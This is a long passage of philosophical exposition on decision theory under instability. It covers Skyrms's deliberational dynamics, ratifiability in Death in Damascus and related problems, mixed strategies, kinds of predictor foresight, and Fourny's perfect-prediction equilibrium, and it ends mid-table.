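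He gets there only if his steps are small enough. If k is 0.1, his first step takes him from 0.8 down to about 0.17 and his second back up to about 0.85, and he keeps swinging between values near 0.15 and 0.85. Armendt says that continuous versions of this kind of deliberation are sure to reach equilibrium in Death in Damascus. Versions with separate steps may oscillate, but a further assumption, such as that the agent learns less and less over time, can guarantee that they converge too.

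Nash dynamics is one of many rules that "seek the good". Pacuit (2012) discusses this class in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, in a lecture on Skyrms's book. By Pacuit's definition, a rule seeks the good if it raises the probability of an option only when that option is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such options whenever there are any. All these rules come to rest at the same points, those where no option is better than the status quo.

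*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives another example, a rule that multiplies each option's probability by its expected utility and divides by the expected utility of the status quo. Under this rule, the man's first step takes him to 0.584 instead of 0.578. Unlike Nash dynamics, the rule can never raise a probability from zero. A man who began certain that he would stay would remain certain, however much better Aleppo looked, so the rule seeks the good only while every option has a positive probability.

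If the agent is certain that she will choose a, her probabilities are at rest exactly when a is ratifiable. This is because, given her certainty, the status quo is worth EU(a | a) and any other option b is worth EU(b | a). Deliberation also has mixed resting points, where she remains unsure what she will do.

### The Psychopath Button

Let x be the agent's probability that she will press the button. Pressing then has an expected utility of 4.5 − 99x, as before, and not pressing is worth 0. The two options are equally good when x is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, and her deliberation settles there. When x is lower, pressing looks better and x rises; when x is higher, pressing looks worse and x falls. At the resting point she gives probability 1/11 to being a psychopath, so a 1/11 chance of losing 100 balances a 10/11 chance of gaining 10.

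This calculation assumes that her probability of being a psychopath *given that she presses* stays at 0.95 while x changes. Joyce calls this free updating and contrasts it with constrained updating, in which the agent keeps the probability of each act given the state fixed. The constrained deliberator thinks the statistics about what psychopaths do apply to her too, however strongly she feels inclined either way.

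In Joyce's version of Egan's Murder Lesion, the point where deliberation comes to rest depends on which conditional probabilities the agent keeps fixed. She has a gun aimed at a king. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people in her position have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so that they would miss. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion shoot, as do 10 per cent of those without it. She is indifferent between shooting and not shooting when her probability of having the lesion is 0.5. By the original statistics, that probability is 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she does not. If she keeps these two probabilities of having the lesion fixed, she comes to rest with a probability of 0.6 that she will shoot. If she instead keeps the 70 and 10 per cent rates of shooting fixed, she comes to rest at 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 ×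 0.1 = 0.4.

So whether she ends up leaning towards or away from shooting depends on which conditional probabilities she holds fixed. Joyce prefers constrained updating here but admits having no principled argument against the alternative. In the Psychopath Button the difference is smaller. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.1 that she will press settles at about 0.067 under constrained updating, so she still leans heavily against pressing.

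Schwarz raises a more basic question about the updates. Why is it rational for an agent to become very slightly more confident that she will choose an option when she discovers that it has the higher expected utility? Joyce would answer that the agent expects to act rationally, so discovering her preference is evidence about what she will do. That explains why her confidence should rise but not by how much, and nothing she knows about herself seems to fix the value of k. This does little harm when every reasonable value leads to the same resting point, but it is more worrying when there are several resting points.

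### Where the agent begins

In the three-option problem, an agent who thinks predictions of A and B are equally likely prefers C only if she is more than about 90.5 per cent sure that the predictor predicted C. If the predictor is perfect, she must be just as sure that she will choose C, so the course of her deliberation depends on how likely she initially thinks she is to choose each option.

An agent who starts with a probability of 0.9 for C finds A and B slightly better than C. One step of Nash dynamics with k = 1 lowers her probability for C to about 0.83, and she ends up evenly divided between A and B. If she starts at 0.92, she becomes certain that she will choose C. At either end point, further deliberation leaves her probabilities unchanged. An agent who starts by thinking all three options equally likely never comes close to settling on C, so her deliberation avoids the poor ratifiable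 option that Harper's rule and lexical ratificationism require.

Being evenly divided between A and B does not always keep a deliberator from choosing C. In one variant, A and B each yield 5 if the predictor foresaw that option and 9 if the predictor foresaw the other, while C yields 1 if foreseen and y if the predictor foresaw A or B. The closed-set rule requires C once y exceeds 5 if every incentive counts, and once y exceeds 9 if only the strongest incentives count. A deliberator who is evenly divided between A and B expects 7 from each, so she starts to move towards C once y exceeds 7. If y is 8, C looks better than A and B at every stage, and she ends up certain that she will choose it. She then expects 1, whereas she would have expected 5 if she had settled on A or B. The even division therefore keeps her from C in some problems that the path rule gets wrong when it counts every incentive,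 but leads her to C in some that the rule gets right when it counts only the strongest.

Schwarz points out that deliberation can also end at the worse of two resting points. Suppose one option yields 10 if a perfect predictor foresaw it and nothing otherwise, while another always yields 9. Both are ratifiable. An agent who starts out thinking she is equally likely to choose either expects 5 from the first and 9 from the second, so she moves towards the second and settles there. If she had compared the resting points and gone straight to the best one, she would have got 10. Schwarz notes that such a leap would not be a response to evidence, whereas each of Skyrms's small steps is. A defender of gradual deliberation can add that an agent with no reason to think the predictor foresaw the first option is right to be wary of it.

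With more than two options, deliberation may not approach any resting point. Armendt cites Greg Lauro and Simon Huttegger for the claim that a given rule does not always have a stable equilibrium. The following problem, again with a perfect predictor, shows how this can happen.

| | Predicted: A | Predicted: B | Predicted: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Choose B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Choose C | −1 | 1 | 0 |

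The agent is at rest if she gives each option a probability of one third. If she starts anywhere else and follows a continuous version of Joyce's multiplying rule (with a constant added to the payoffs to keep them positive), her probabilities circle that point forever without converging on it. This happens only if a correct prediction pays exactly 0. If it pays slightly more, her probabilities spiral outwards, and if it pays slightly less, they spiral inwards.

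Skyrms's book also discusses structural stability, which means that the course of deliberation keeps its general shape when the details change a little. This problem lacks that property, but Death in Damascus has it. If travel lowers the man's payoff by c, his resting point moves from 0.5 to 0.5 + c/1.6, and he still approaches it from either side as long as c is below 0.8. Nobody knows the payoffs of a real decision exactly, so a theory of deliberation gives usable advice only where small errors in the payoffs make little difference.

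### What a resting point permits

At a mixed resting point, the options the agent is still considering have equal expected utility. Philosophers disagree about what she may then do and whether she had to reach that point before acting.

Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that a fully rational person is always at a resting point of deliberation. Armendt reports that Arntzenius uses the story of gradual deliberation only to help show that this point exists. An agent who acts at the resting point performs a mixed act, in which each option has the probability she gives to choosing it. Arntzenius also holds that foreseeable regret counts against the rationality of an act. This objection does not apply at the resting point because, given the agent's beliefs there, no option would be better than the mixture.

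Joyce accepts that an agent should not act before she reaches the resting point, but has a different reason and a different view of regret. The reason is that she should use all the evidence available to her about what her acts would cause, and where her choice is evidence of a prediction, her own preferences are part of that evidence. She has more of it to take in until she comes to rest. She may then pick any option that still has a positive probability. Joyce's slides distinguish two principles that would forbid this:

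- The strong principle says that an option is irrational if the agent knows that she will regret it once she has chosen it.
- The weak principle says this only if she also has an alternative that she would not regret.

Joyce rejects the strong principle, and he is surely right, because it rules out both cities. The weak principle rules out neither city in the Damascus case, but in the three-option problem it amounts to the ratificationist requirement and rules out A and B.

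Armendt thinks that causal decision theory needs neither of these additions. At every moment it endorses whatever has the highest expected utility by the agent's current beliefs, and this is correct for those beliefs whether or not they have settled. Armendt accuses Egan of applying an earlier endorsement after the agent's beliefs have changed. Someone who is almost sure that she will not shoot has reason to shoot, but as soon as she notices this, she has reason to think that she would miss, and the theory then recommends refraining. Armendt agrees with Joyce about regret. He also points out that thinking takes time, so it can be rational to stop before one's beliefs settle, and Joyce would allow this when further deliberation has serious enough drawbacks.

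The three accounts differ less in practice than this suggests. Finding the exact resting point of an uneven problem is hard, and nobody would do it in ordinary life. Armendt therefore proposes a heuristic that he thinks all three can accept. If a couple of steps show the agent that her reasoning will keep cycling, she should just pick an option.

This advice sounds sensible for the man in Damascus, but much less so for someone facing the Psychopath Button, where one mistake is much worse than the other. Joyce replies that causal decision theory tells the agent to deliberate until she leans strongly against pressing. But he also holds that once she is in that state, she may press without being irrational. Deliberation therefore leaves the same gap here as the closed-set rule.

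Some critics object that deliberation ought to end with an option, and indecision is not one. This did not trouble Schwarz in 2014, who recommended indecision about the black and white boxes. By 2021, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz was less satisfied with that answer. On this later view, a theory of rational choice should link an agent's beliefs and desires to what she does, and not merely to what she expects to do. It should be possible to build an ideal agent from the theory's instructions, which should still cover cases with no ratifiable option. The later view seems better, because a man who is perfectly undecided between Damascus and Aleppo will still be in one of them tomorrow, and a theory that recommends only indecision leaves out how he gets there.

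### Being unsure and tossing a coin

One could fill this gap with a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice to a chance device with stated probabilities. A mixed strategy is a separate option that the agent can choose, whereas her probabilities for her own acts are only beliefs about herself. A man who is evenly undecided and a man who decides by tossing a fair coin both give staying a probability of one half, but they may not be equally hard for Death to predict.

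Joyce uses Murder Lesion to show that an agent's deliberation can have a mixed resting point even when no mixed strategy is ratifiable for her. Suppose the would-be assassin can use a device that makes her shoot with probability p, and her use of it is unconnected with the lesion. Her probability of having the lesion then stays at 0.3, so shooting outright has an expected utility of 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, while using the device has an expected utility of 4p. For any p below 1, she would rather shoot than use the device, so no mixed strategy is ratifiable.

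Suppose nobody can predict the outcome of the randomising device. The expected utility of a mixed strategy, given that the agent adopts it, is then the average of the expected utilities of the options it mixes, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture. This average is lower than the expected utility of the best of those options unless they are all equally good. A mixed strategy is therefore ratifiable only if, given that the agent adopts it, all the options it mixes are equally good and none of her other options is better.

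Tossing a fair coin is ratifiable in Death in Damascus if Death, foreseeing the toss, is equally likely to have written down either city. The toss then gives the man an even chance of survival, the same as he would get by simply going to either city. Harper recommends the coin for this reason. If Death writes "Damascus" six times in ten when he foresees a coin toss, the coin is no longer ratifiable, because going to Aleppo would give the man a 60 per cent chance of survival.

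Harper also uses mixed strategies to handle poor ratifiable options. In the three-option problem, the agent might be able to toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, with the predictor able to foresee that she will toss it but not how it will fall. Given that she decides to toss, tossing, A and B are each worth 9.5 and C is worth nothing, so tossing is ratifiable. Under Harper's rule, she should toss rather than choose C unless her probability that the predictor foresaw C is above the same threshold as before. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* reports that Harper treats Skyrms's three shells the same way, by mixing the second and third.

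These recommendations are odd because, if the agent chooses to toss the fair coin, staying in Damascus or tossing any biased coin would be exactly as good. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, describes the fair coin as uniquely but weakly self-ratifying. It is the only strategy that is optimal given that the agent chooses it, but its rivals are equally good given that choice. If the agent chooses one of the rivals instead, the fair coin is not optimal. Gibbard admits to being unsure what to say about this.

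Gibbard was replying to Edward McClennen, who thought the oddity arises from playing against another rational agent. Gibbard argues that it arises wherever a strategy is evidence about something the agent cannot affect. In his example, which has no opponent, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the same gene makes people reckless about smoking. The higher the probability of smoking a person chooses, the more likely she is to have the gene. Suppose she values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, smoking is certain to cause cancer if she has the gene, and her probability of having it equals p, the probability of smoking she chooses. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10p and abstaining is worth 0. At p = 0.1 they are equal, so every other gamble between them is equally good. But if she adopted any other gamble, p would change and she would have reason to abandon it.

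Gibbard thinks the problem may have a solution in games, because the correct theory of rationality may allow a player more than one choice. Her opponent could then know that she is rational without knowing what she will do. The equilibrium requires only that each player assign the right probabilities to the other's moves, so neither has to randomise. Gibbard sees no similar solution for the smoker, and suggests that there may be no ideally rational thing for her to do.

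### Doing without a device

Weirich designed self-support for agents who have no ratifiable mixed strategy. They may lack a randomising device, or using one may be a bad idea. Skyrms lists several ways randomising can fail against the Mean Demon. The agent may lose so much by randomising that either act is better, or the demon may predict that she will randomise, or predict the device's result. Joyce adds that an agent can often ignore the result. If Death knows that the man can do this, the man may not go to Aleppo even if his coin selects it.

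Peterson doubts that Weirich needs to give up Nash equilibrium for this reason. On one common view, a mixed strategy only represents what other agents believe about someone's choice, so an agent has mixed strategies available however she makes up her mind, even without a coin to flip. Peterson reports that Weirich replies with a game in which two agents assign different probabilities to a third agent's options. No single set of probabilities represents what they both believe, so the third agent has no mixed strategy in this sense. Peterson answers that agents, perhaps including groups, may sometimes make genuinely random choices without any device, even if we do not yet understand how.

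Weirich's reply to the first suggestion seems to succeed, and the problems with accurate predictors provide another objection to it. If Death is right nine times in ten about which city the man ends up in, then Death is not evenly uncertain about where he will go, so no fair mixture represents Death's beliefs. Peterson's second suggestion is harder to dismiss. If people can choose at random at will, and nobody can foresee the result, then more problems have a ratifiable option than Weirich supposes. But some still have none, because a predictor can punish anyone who chooses at random, as Death does in Weirich's version of the story. Armendt, who mentions that version, warns against adding an option to a decision problem and solving the new problem instead.

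In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed asks what the man should do if he can pay a small price to use a coin. Death can predict the man's own choices as well as ever, but not how the coin will land. Ahmed thinks it obvious that the man should pay, since it is better to play hide-and-seek against someone who cannot predict where you will hide. Causal decision theory never recommends paying, and Ahmed concludes that it is false.

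To see why it never does, suppose the price is 0.01. Whatever the man's probability of staying, the expected utilities of the two cities add up to 1, so one of them is worth at least 0.5, while the coin is worth only 0.49. Deliberation does not help, because when the man comes to rest he thinks his chances are already even in either city and sees no point in paying for the coin. Yet if Death foresees their picks, nine in ten of the men who come to rest and then pick a city die, compared with only half of those who pay for the coin.

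The argument has the same form as in the Frustrater case, where the plain formula never recommends the envelope. But Solomon's defence of the formula, which appeals to risk aversion, does not apply here. At least one city always offers a chance of survival as good as the coin's and costs nothing, so even the most cautious causal decision theorist has no reason to pay. She can still say that survival rates are irrelevant, as she does about the wealth of people who take one box. That reply is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor foresaw, because neither city is better than the coin for every prediction Death might have written.

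The path rules give different verdicts on the coin, as they did on the envelope. Suppose that if Death foresaw that the man would pay for the coin, he was equally likely to have written either city. If every incentive counts, arrows lead from each city to the coin and from the coin back to each city, so all three options form one closed set. The rule then selects the coin, because its self-conditional expected utility is 0.49, against 0.1 for each city. If only the strongest incentives count, no arrow leads to the coin and the rule forbids it. Anyone persuaded by Ahmed therefore has a second reason to count every incentive, but must then also accept one-boxing when Newcomb's problem and the Frustrater are combined.

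### Indecision that a predictor can foresee

Tossing a coin helps the man against Death because Death cannot foresee how it will land. In a later post, Schwarz considers a case where Death can foresee how a state of indecision will resolve. Suppose death is worth −10 and survival 0, and Death always knows which city the man will end up in, however he comes to go there. Skyrms's model values indecision evenly balanced between the two cities at −5, the average of their expected utilities. Schwarz thinks the value should be −10, because an undecided man is certain to die. But the man does not know which city Death is waiting in, so he thinks that deciding outright on either would have given him an even chance of survival. Indecision is then no more stable than a decision, and the man has no stable state to settle into.

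The case becomes more pressing if Death is always right about undecided people but right only 60 per cent of the time about people who decide. A man who decides on a city then has a 40 per cent chance of surviving, while a man who stays undecided has none. Arguably he should choose a city, no matter which, although he will then think that the other would have been better. Schwarz's reason is that the same consideration would count against the other city if he chose that instead, which is Weirich's appeal to futility in other words. If we treat indecision as an option that brings certain death whatever the entry, the closed-set rule agrees, because no arrow leads to indecision and the cities form a closed set without it.

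Dmitri Gallow, in a comment on the post, objects to treating indecision as an option. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every such problem has an equilibrium in Skyrms's sense. In this case, the equilibrium assigns probability one half to each city and zero to indecision. But being evenly divided between the cities is indecision, so the theory would both require it and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but replies that it may still be the solution to a problem, and that its value must then include any penalties it attracts. He seems right about the penalties. In his post's example, Death's sister strikes down anyone who ends up unsure what he will do, and that uncertainty would be harmful however the options were defined.

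Schwarz mentions that in problems without an equilibrium, every option might be irrational, decision theory might give no verdict, or it might be indeterminate which options are permissible. The most developed suggestion is to evaluate sets of options as well as single ones. A set is ratifiable if, supposing the agent will choose from it, its members are on average at least as good as the alternatives. The agent should consider only the options in the best ratifiable set. If some state of indecision among those options is stable, that state is the solution. Otherwise, she may choose any of them. For the man who is bound to die if undecided, the set containing both cities is ratifiable, and he may go to either.

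This comes close to a closed set followed by a second stage, but it does not require that every member be reachable from every other. Newcomb's problem shows why that requirement matters. The set containing both of the agent's options is trivially ratifiable because there are no alternatives outside it. If she starts out evenly undecided, she thinks there is an even chance that the million is there, and the set is worth about $500,500 on average. The set containing only the option of taking both boxes is worth $101,000. The larger set is therefore best, no state of indecision within it is stable, and she may take one box.

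## Prescience and the conditions under which it fails

"Death foresees where the man will be" can mean at least three things: that Death wrote down the right city on this occasion, that the man's choice is strong evidence of what Death wrote, or that Death would have written the right city whatever the man had chosen. Ratifiability and self-support use only the second meaning, and an agent who believes something else about the predictor may face no instability.

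### Three kinds of foresight

Let K(a) be the state in which the predictor has predicted option a.

- *Actual foresight*: the agent does a, and K(a) is true.
- *Evidential foresight*: for every option a, P(K(a) | a) is high.
- *Counterfactual foresight*: for every option a, if the agent were to do a, K(a) would be true.

A predictor can be right often without the agent's choice being evidence of what was predicted. Suppose Death writes "Damascus" in every entry. He is right about everyone who stays there, so if nine people in ten stay, he is right nine times in ten. But anyone who goes to Aleppo is safe. Death's overall record therefore does not show that the man's position is unstable. The man needs to know how often Death is right about people who stay and how often he is right about people who leave.

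Evidential foresight does not imply counterfactual foresight. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists accept that taking one box is excellent evidence that the predictor predicted this choice. But because the predictor has already made the prediction, they deny that it would have been different if the agent had chosen differently.

Some philosophers think an agent should take only one box when the predictor is certain to be right, since she then seems to be choosing between a million dollars and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Howard Sobel, who argues that certainty makes no difference. Someone who takes one box is sure to get the million, but she would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

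| | Imagine one box | Imagine both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Suppose one box chosen | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Suppose both boxes chosen | 0 | 1,000 |

If the predictor also had counterfactual foresight, a different choice would have meant a different prediction. Both rows would then contain 1,000,000 and 1,000. In general, EU(b | a) would equal U(b, K(b)) for every a. Gibbard and Harper's counterfactual formula can express this, but the formula with fixed states cannot, because the prediction would no longer be outside the agent's influence in the relevant sense. The agent would be choosing between outcomes that each combine an option with its matching prediction.

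Instability would then disappear. Every incentive would lead to an option with a better matching outcome, so no path could return to where it started. In a finite problem, the option with the best matching outcome would be ratifiable. The man in Damascus would expect to die in either city, so he would stay to avoid the journey. In the three-option problem, the agent would take A or B and receive 9. The cycles in the earlier sections therefore arise only when the choice is good evidence of the prediction and the prediction would have been the same if the agent had chosen otherwise.

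One might doubt that the prediction would have been the same if the agent had acted differently. If the laws of nature and the distant past together determine everything, then an agent who had acted differently would have had a different past or broken a law, and perhaps the prediction would have been different too. Lewis's usual answer is to keep the earlier past as it was and imagine a small departure from the laws just before the act. Arif Ahmed has argued that causal decision theory goes wrong in a deterministic world, and several philosophers have since amended or defended the theory. A related debate concerns agents who already know what their choices will lead to. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that such agents pose no new problem for causal decision theory, and that some of the alleged problems lie in our theories of what to keep fixed when we imagine an act.

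### Prescience in Weirich's ideal games

Weirich assumes prescience throughout his treatment of ideal games. He introduces it as the power of agents to anticipate each other and admits that this is only a rough characterisation. He rejects two convenient stipulations that would sharpen it. The first is that a game is ideal only if every agent adopts a strategy that leaves no incentive to switch. Matching Pennies without randomising would then not be an ideal game, and nobody could use it against Nash equilibrium. The second is that a game is ideal only if it has a solution, which would make it trivial that every ideal game has one.

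Weirich's argument about Matching Pennies requires evidential foresight without counterfactual foresight. The player who wants a match first treats his showing heads as evidence of what his opponent foresaw, and then imagines showing tails while her penny stays as it is. If she would have foreseen tails too, she would have shown heads, and he would have gained nothing by switching.

Prescience also cannot mean that he knows her move before he makes his own choice. Suppose he knows for certain that she shows tails. Nothing he supposes about his own choice will change that, so EU(tails | heads) and EU(tails | tails) are both 1, and showing tails is ratifiable. This would remove the futility Weirich describes, which requires a player whose view of his opponent changes with what he supposes about himself. A power to anticipate fits this requirement better than information he has at the outset.

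### How accurate the predictor must be

Evidential foresight comes in degrees. Suppose living is worth 10 to the man in Damascus, dying is worth 0, and travelling to Aleppo subtracts 2 from either value. Death predicts correctly with probability q whichever city the man chooses.

If the man supposes that he stays in Damascus, staying is worth 10(1 − q) and leaving is worth 10q − 2, so Damascus is ratifiable when q is at most 0.6. If he supposes that he goes to Aleppo, going is worth 8 − 10q and staying is worth 10q, so Aleppo is ratifiable when q is at most 0.4.

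| Death's accuracy | Ratifiable cities | Closed sets |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.4 | Both | {Damascus}; {Aleppo} |
| Above 0.4, at most 0.6 | Damascus | {Damascus} |
| Above 0.6 | Neither | {Damascus, Aleppo} |

When Death's accuracy is below one half, the man's presence in a city is evidence that Death will be in the other one, so either choice can support itself. If life is worth L more than death and travel costs c, Damascus becomes unratifiable when Death's accuracy exceeds (1 + c/L)/2, and Aleppo when it exceeds (1 − c/L)/2. Both thresholds are one half if travel costs nothing. As the travel cost rises, Death must be more accurate to make both cities unratifiable.

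The closed-set rule therefore requires the man to stay when Death's accuracy is 0.6, but lets him go to Aleppo when it is 0.61. This is hard to justify, because Aleppo becomes slightly more dangerous as Death's accuracy rises. Both versions of the second stage of selection fix this by requiring him to stay, because at every level of accuracy staying has a self-conditional expected utility 2 higher than going and a degree of ratifiability 4 higher.

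There is no such threshold for one-boxing, or for any other option that is worse than a particular alternative in every state. Accuracy matters only when the better option depends on the prediction.

### Agents who know what the predictor knows

The relevant accuracy is also relative to what the agent already knows about herself. Eells's argument that a rational agent's choice gives her no evidence about the prediction relies on *screening off*. If C is a common cause of a sign S and an effect E, then someone who knows that C is present learns nothing more about E from S:

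P(E | C and S) = P(E | C).

A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but it adds nothing for someone who has already measured the air pressure. In Eells's argument, the agent's beliefs and desires (C) correspond to the air pressure, her choice (S) to the barometer reading, and the prediction (E) to the storm.

Suppose that, in Death in Damascus, half of people are homebodies and half are wanderers. Death can tell which type each person is, and he writes "Damascus" for every homebody and "Aleppo" for every wanderer. Nine in ten homebodies stay in Damascus, and nine in ten wanderers leave for Aleppo. A man who does not know his type should think that Death's entry will match his choice with probability 0.9, so each choice gives him reason to prefer the other. If he knows he is a homebody, however, he knows that the entry is Damascus. Staying is then worth 0 and leaving is worth 8, whichever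 he supposes he will do, so he should go to Aleppo, which is the only ratifiable choice.

But nine in ten homebodies stay. Although knowing that they are homebodies would remove the cycle, if they all acted on that knowledge, they would all leave, and Death would be wrong about every one of them. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, agents who know everything the predictor knew should take both boxes whatever that was, and the predictor can be right about all of them by predicting that they will. Screening off is therefore much more plausible as an account of Newcomb's problem than as a solution to Death in Damascus. This agrees with the conclusion of *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*.

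Self-knowledge may also be incomplete. Lewis and John Pollock object that some agents do not know their beliefs and desires, or do not choose according to them, and that a decision theory should advise these agents too. Huttegger, who in 2023 defended a form of Eells's approach for Newcomb's problem, notes that evidential and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more than the agent about how she decides. The thresholds above show how much more Death would have to know. Let r be the probability, given everything the man knows about himself, that Death's entry matches his choice, whichever city he picks. Then r replaces q. If r is 0.55, staying is ratifiable, however accurately Death predicts people in general, but if r is 0.7, the cycle returns.

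### Probabilities for one's own acts

Levi holds that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her own acts, which raises a problem before any question of accuracy. He therefore rejects both Jeffrey's evidential theory and Joyce's causal theory, and he thinks Newcomb's problem itself relies on probabilities nobody could have.

Joyce thinks that deliberators may have probabilities for their own acts, but he replies that causal decision theory does not need them, because it uses the probability of a counterfactual, or of a state, and never divides by P(a). He also proposes a principle of evidential autonomy, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under which an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the earlier evidence about what she will do, because her decision is itself new evidence. For example, a homebody who is making up his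 mind need not be 90 per cent confident that he will stay home, even if he knows the statistics.

The reply that these probabilities are dispensable protects the plain causal formula but not ratifiability, which uses P(K | a). Still, ratifiability does not require the probabilities for one's own acts that Levi rules out. The man can take the figure of 0.9 directly from Death's record with people who stay, without having any opinion about whether he will stay, provided that conditional probability is not defined as a ratio. None of the thresholds in the table depended on a probability for his own act. Levi's objection does much more damage to Skyrms's account of deliberation, in which those probabilities change at every step.

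### Two players who foresee each other

Death can foresee the man's choice without the man foreseeing Death's entry. In an ideal game, however, both players are supposed to be prescient, and in Matching Pennies this leads to a contradiction if both also choose the best response to what they foresee. If the pennies match, the second player foresaw the first player's side and should have shown the other. If they differ, the first player foresaw the second player's side and should have shown the same one. Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan (2024) point out in *Equilibria in multiagent online problems with predictions* that players who predict their opponents perfectly and choose best responses are in a Nash equilibrium. Matching Pennies has no such equilibrium in pure strategies.

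Imperfect foresight has a similar limit. Suppose each player forecasts a definite side and plays the best response to it. The first player wins exactly when his forecast is right, and the second wins exactly when hers is. Their accuracies therefore add up to 1, so they cannot both do better than chance.

Foresight, definite moves and best responses cannot all hold in such a game, and authors differ about which to give up. The standard treatment gives up definite moves. Each player tosses a penny and foresees that the other will do so, but not how the penny will land. Gibbard keeps definite moves and lets each player know only the right probabilities for the other's move. Peterson would allow genuinely random choices made without a randomizing device. Weirich keeps both foresight and definite moves, and gives up the requirement that each player respond best. In his version one player loses,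 has foreseen that he will lose, and may still be rational because his incentive to switch is futile. This idea underlies Weirich's strategic equilibrium, in which each strategy need only be self-supporting given the others.

### The agent who does the opposite

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. He imagined someone who wants to do the opposite of whatever a predictor predicts. If she has the same data as the predictor and can calculate equally well, she can work out the prediction and falsify it, so the predictor must fail.

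David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the argument assumes too much about time. The predictor must follow the agent's whole calculation to predict her, including the part in which she repeats his, and she must do the same with his calculation to evade him. Whatever time one of them has, the other could have enough to finish. It does not follow that both could have enough at once, and they cannot if each calculation has to be longer than the other.

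This reply leaves room for one-sided foresight. Death filled in his book weeks ago, and the man cannot retrace how Death did it. Weirich's opponent in Matching Pennies can replicate the player's reasoning as long as that reasoning does not include a complete replica of the opponent's. Mutual prescience through replication is harder to defend. Weirich's agents think instantaneously, so they never run out of time, but that doesn't help if neither calculation can be completed before the other.

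The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes the same difficulty in games between programs that can read each other's code. Two programs that each cooperate only if certain that the other will cooperate form a loop. This loop can be stable, and some such programs do cooperate. But if one program tries to match the other's output and the other tries to avoid a match, no pair of outputs satisfies both. Any prediction in this second kind of loop must be wrong or uninformative.

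A man who does the opposite of what he is predicted to do resembles a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. In *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, Gaifman (1999) takes this kind of analogy with the logic of truth seriously and proposes a principle of acyclicity that blocks paradoxical self-referring reasoning in rational choice. He defends the principle on grounds of coherence and applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. A ban on circular reasoning would stop the man in Damascus from endlessly changing his mind. But if it also forbade him to use his choice as evidence about what Death has predicted, he would lose information that could save his life in the version where Death is better at predicting people who stay.

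### Forecasting probabilities instead of moves

Players who cannot foresee each other's moves might still learn the probabilities of those moves. This seems possible in ordinary Matching Pennies, since each player can come to expect an even mixture and has no reason to depart from it. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that such learning can fail when the players are unsure of each other's payoffs.

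A small change to the payoffs can make the players' forecasts fail. Suppose a match on heads is worth 1.04 to the first player, a match on tails is worth 1, and a loss is worth −1. If p is the probability that his opponent shows heads, heads is worth 2.04p − 1 to him and tails is worth 1 − 2p. These are equal only when p is about 0.495, so if he forecasts an even chance, he shows heads every time. An opponent who expected an even mixture from him is then badly wrong. When she notices, she starts to show tails, which makes his own forecast wrong, and so on. She could keep him indifferent if she knew his payoffs exactly, but she does not.

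In the games Foster and Young describe, this feedback never dies out. They prove that whatever learning rule perfectly rational players use, the forecast probability of some action differs substantially from its true probability for a positive fraction of the time. One therefore cannot defend prescience as something rational players would eventually acquire through experience. The result does not refute Weirich, because his ideal agents know the payoffs and can replicate each other's reasoning, whereas Foster and Young's players have to learn from observed actions.

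In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described the reflective oracle, which avoids both difficulties. It answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. When asked whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than p, it answers yes if the probability is higher, no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly p. The random answers prevent the contradiction, because a program designed to do the opposite of what the oracle forecasts outputs 1 with a probability of one half. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists mathematically, although no ordinary program can compute one.

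Agents who use a reflective oracle to maximise expected utility play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each shows heads with probability one half and knows that the other does the same, but not which side the other's penny will show. A reflective oracle therefore lets players foresee each other's strategies, but only by giving up the ability to foresee each other's moves, which had made the game unstable.

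### Perfect prediction

All these accounts keep the causal test, in which a player imagines changing her own move while the other's stays fixed. Ghislain Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) instead accepts counterfactual foresight. It draws on Jean-Pierre Dupuy's argument that two events can be causally independent even though one would have been different if the other had been. Dupuy illustrated this with measurements on entangled particles, and Fourny applies it to choices. If the agent in Newcomb's problem had taken both boxes, the predictor would have predicted both, so she should take one. Evidential decision theory gives the same result, but Fourny reaches it with counterfactuals and regards his theory as distinct.

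For games, Fourny assumes that in every possible world, players are rational and know each other's strategies. These are the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The argument proceeds by elimination:

1. A player who defects gets at least 1. Nobody would knowingly cooperate and receive 0, so neither outcome in which only one player cooperates can occur.
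2. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain. A player who cooperates is now sure of 2. Nobody would knowingly defect and receive 1, so mutual defection cannot occur either.

Mutual cooperation remains, and Fourny calls it the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. Douglas Hofstadter had reached the same result in 1983 by arguing that identical reasoners in a symmetric game must choose alike. Fourny's procedure does not need symmetry. Each round finds the highest payoff that each player can guarantee, counting only surviving outcomes, and eliminates every outcome that gives any player less than that payoff. For games without ties, Fourny proves that at most one outcome survives, and that no other outcome is better for both players.

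One of Fourny's own examples shows how it works without symmetry.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
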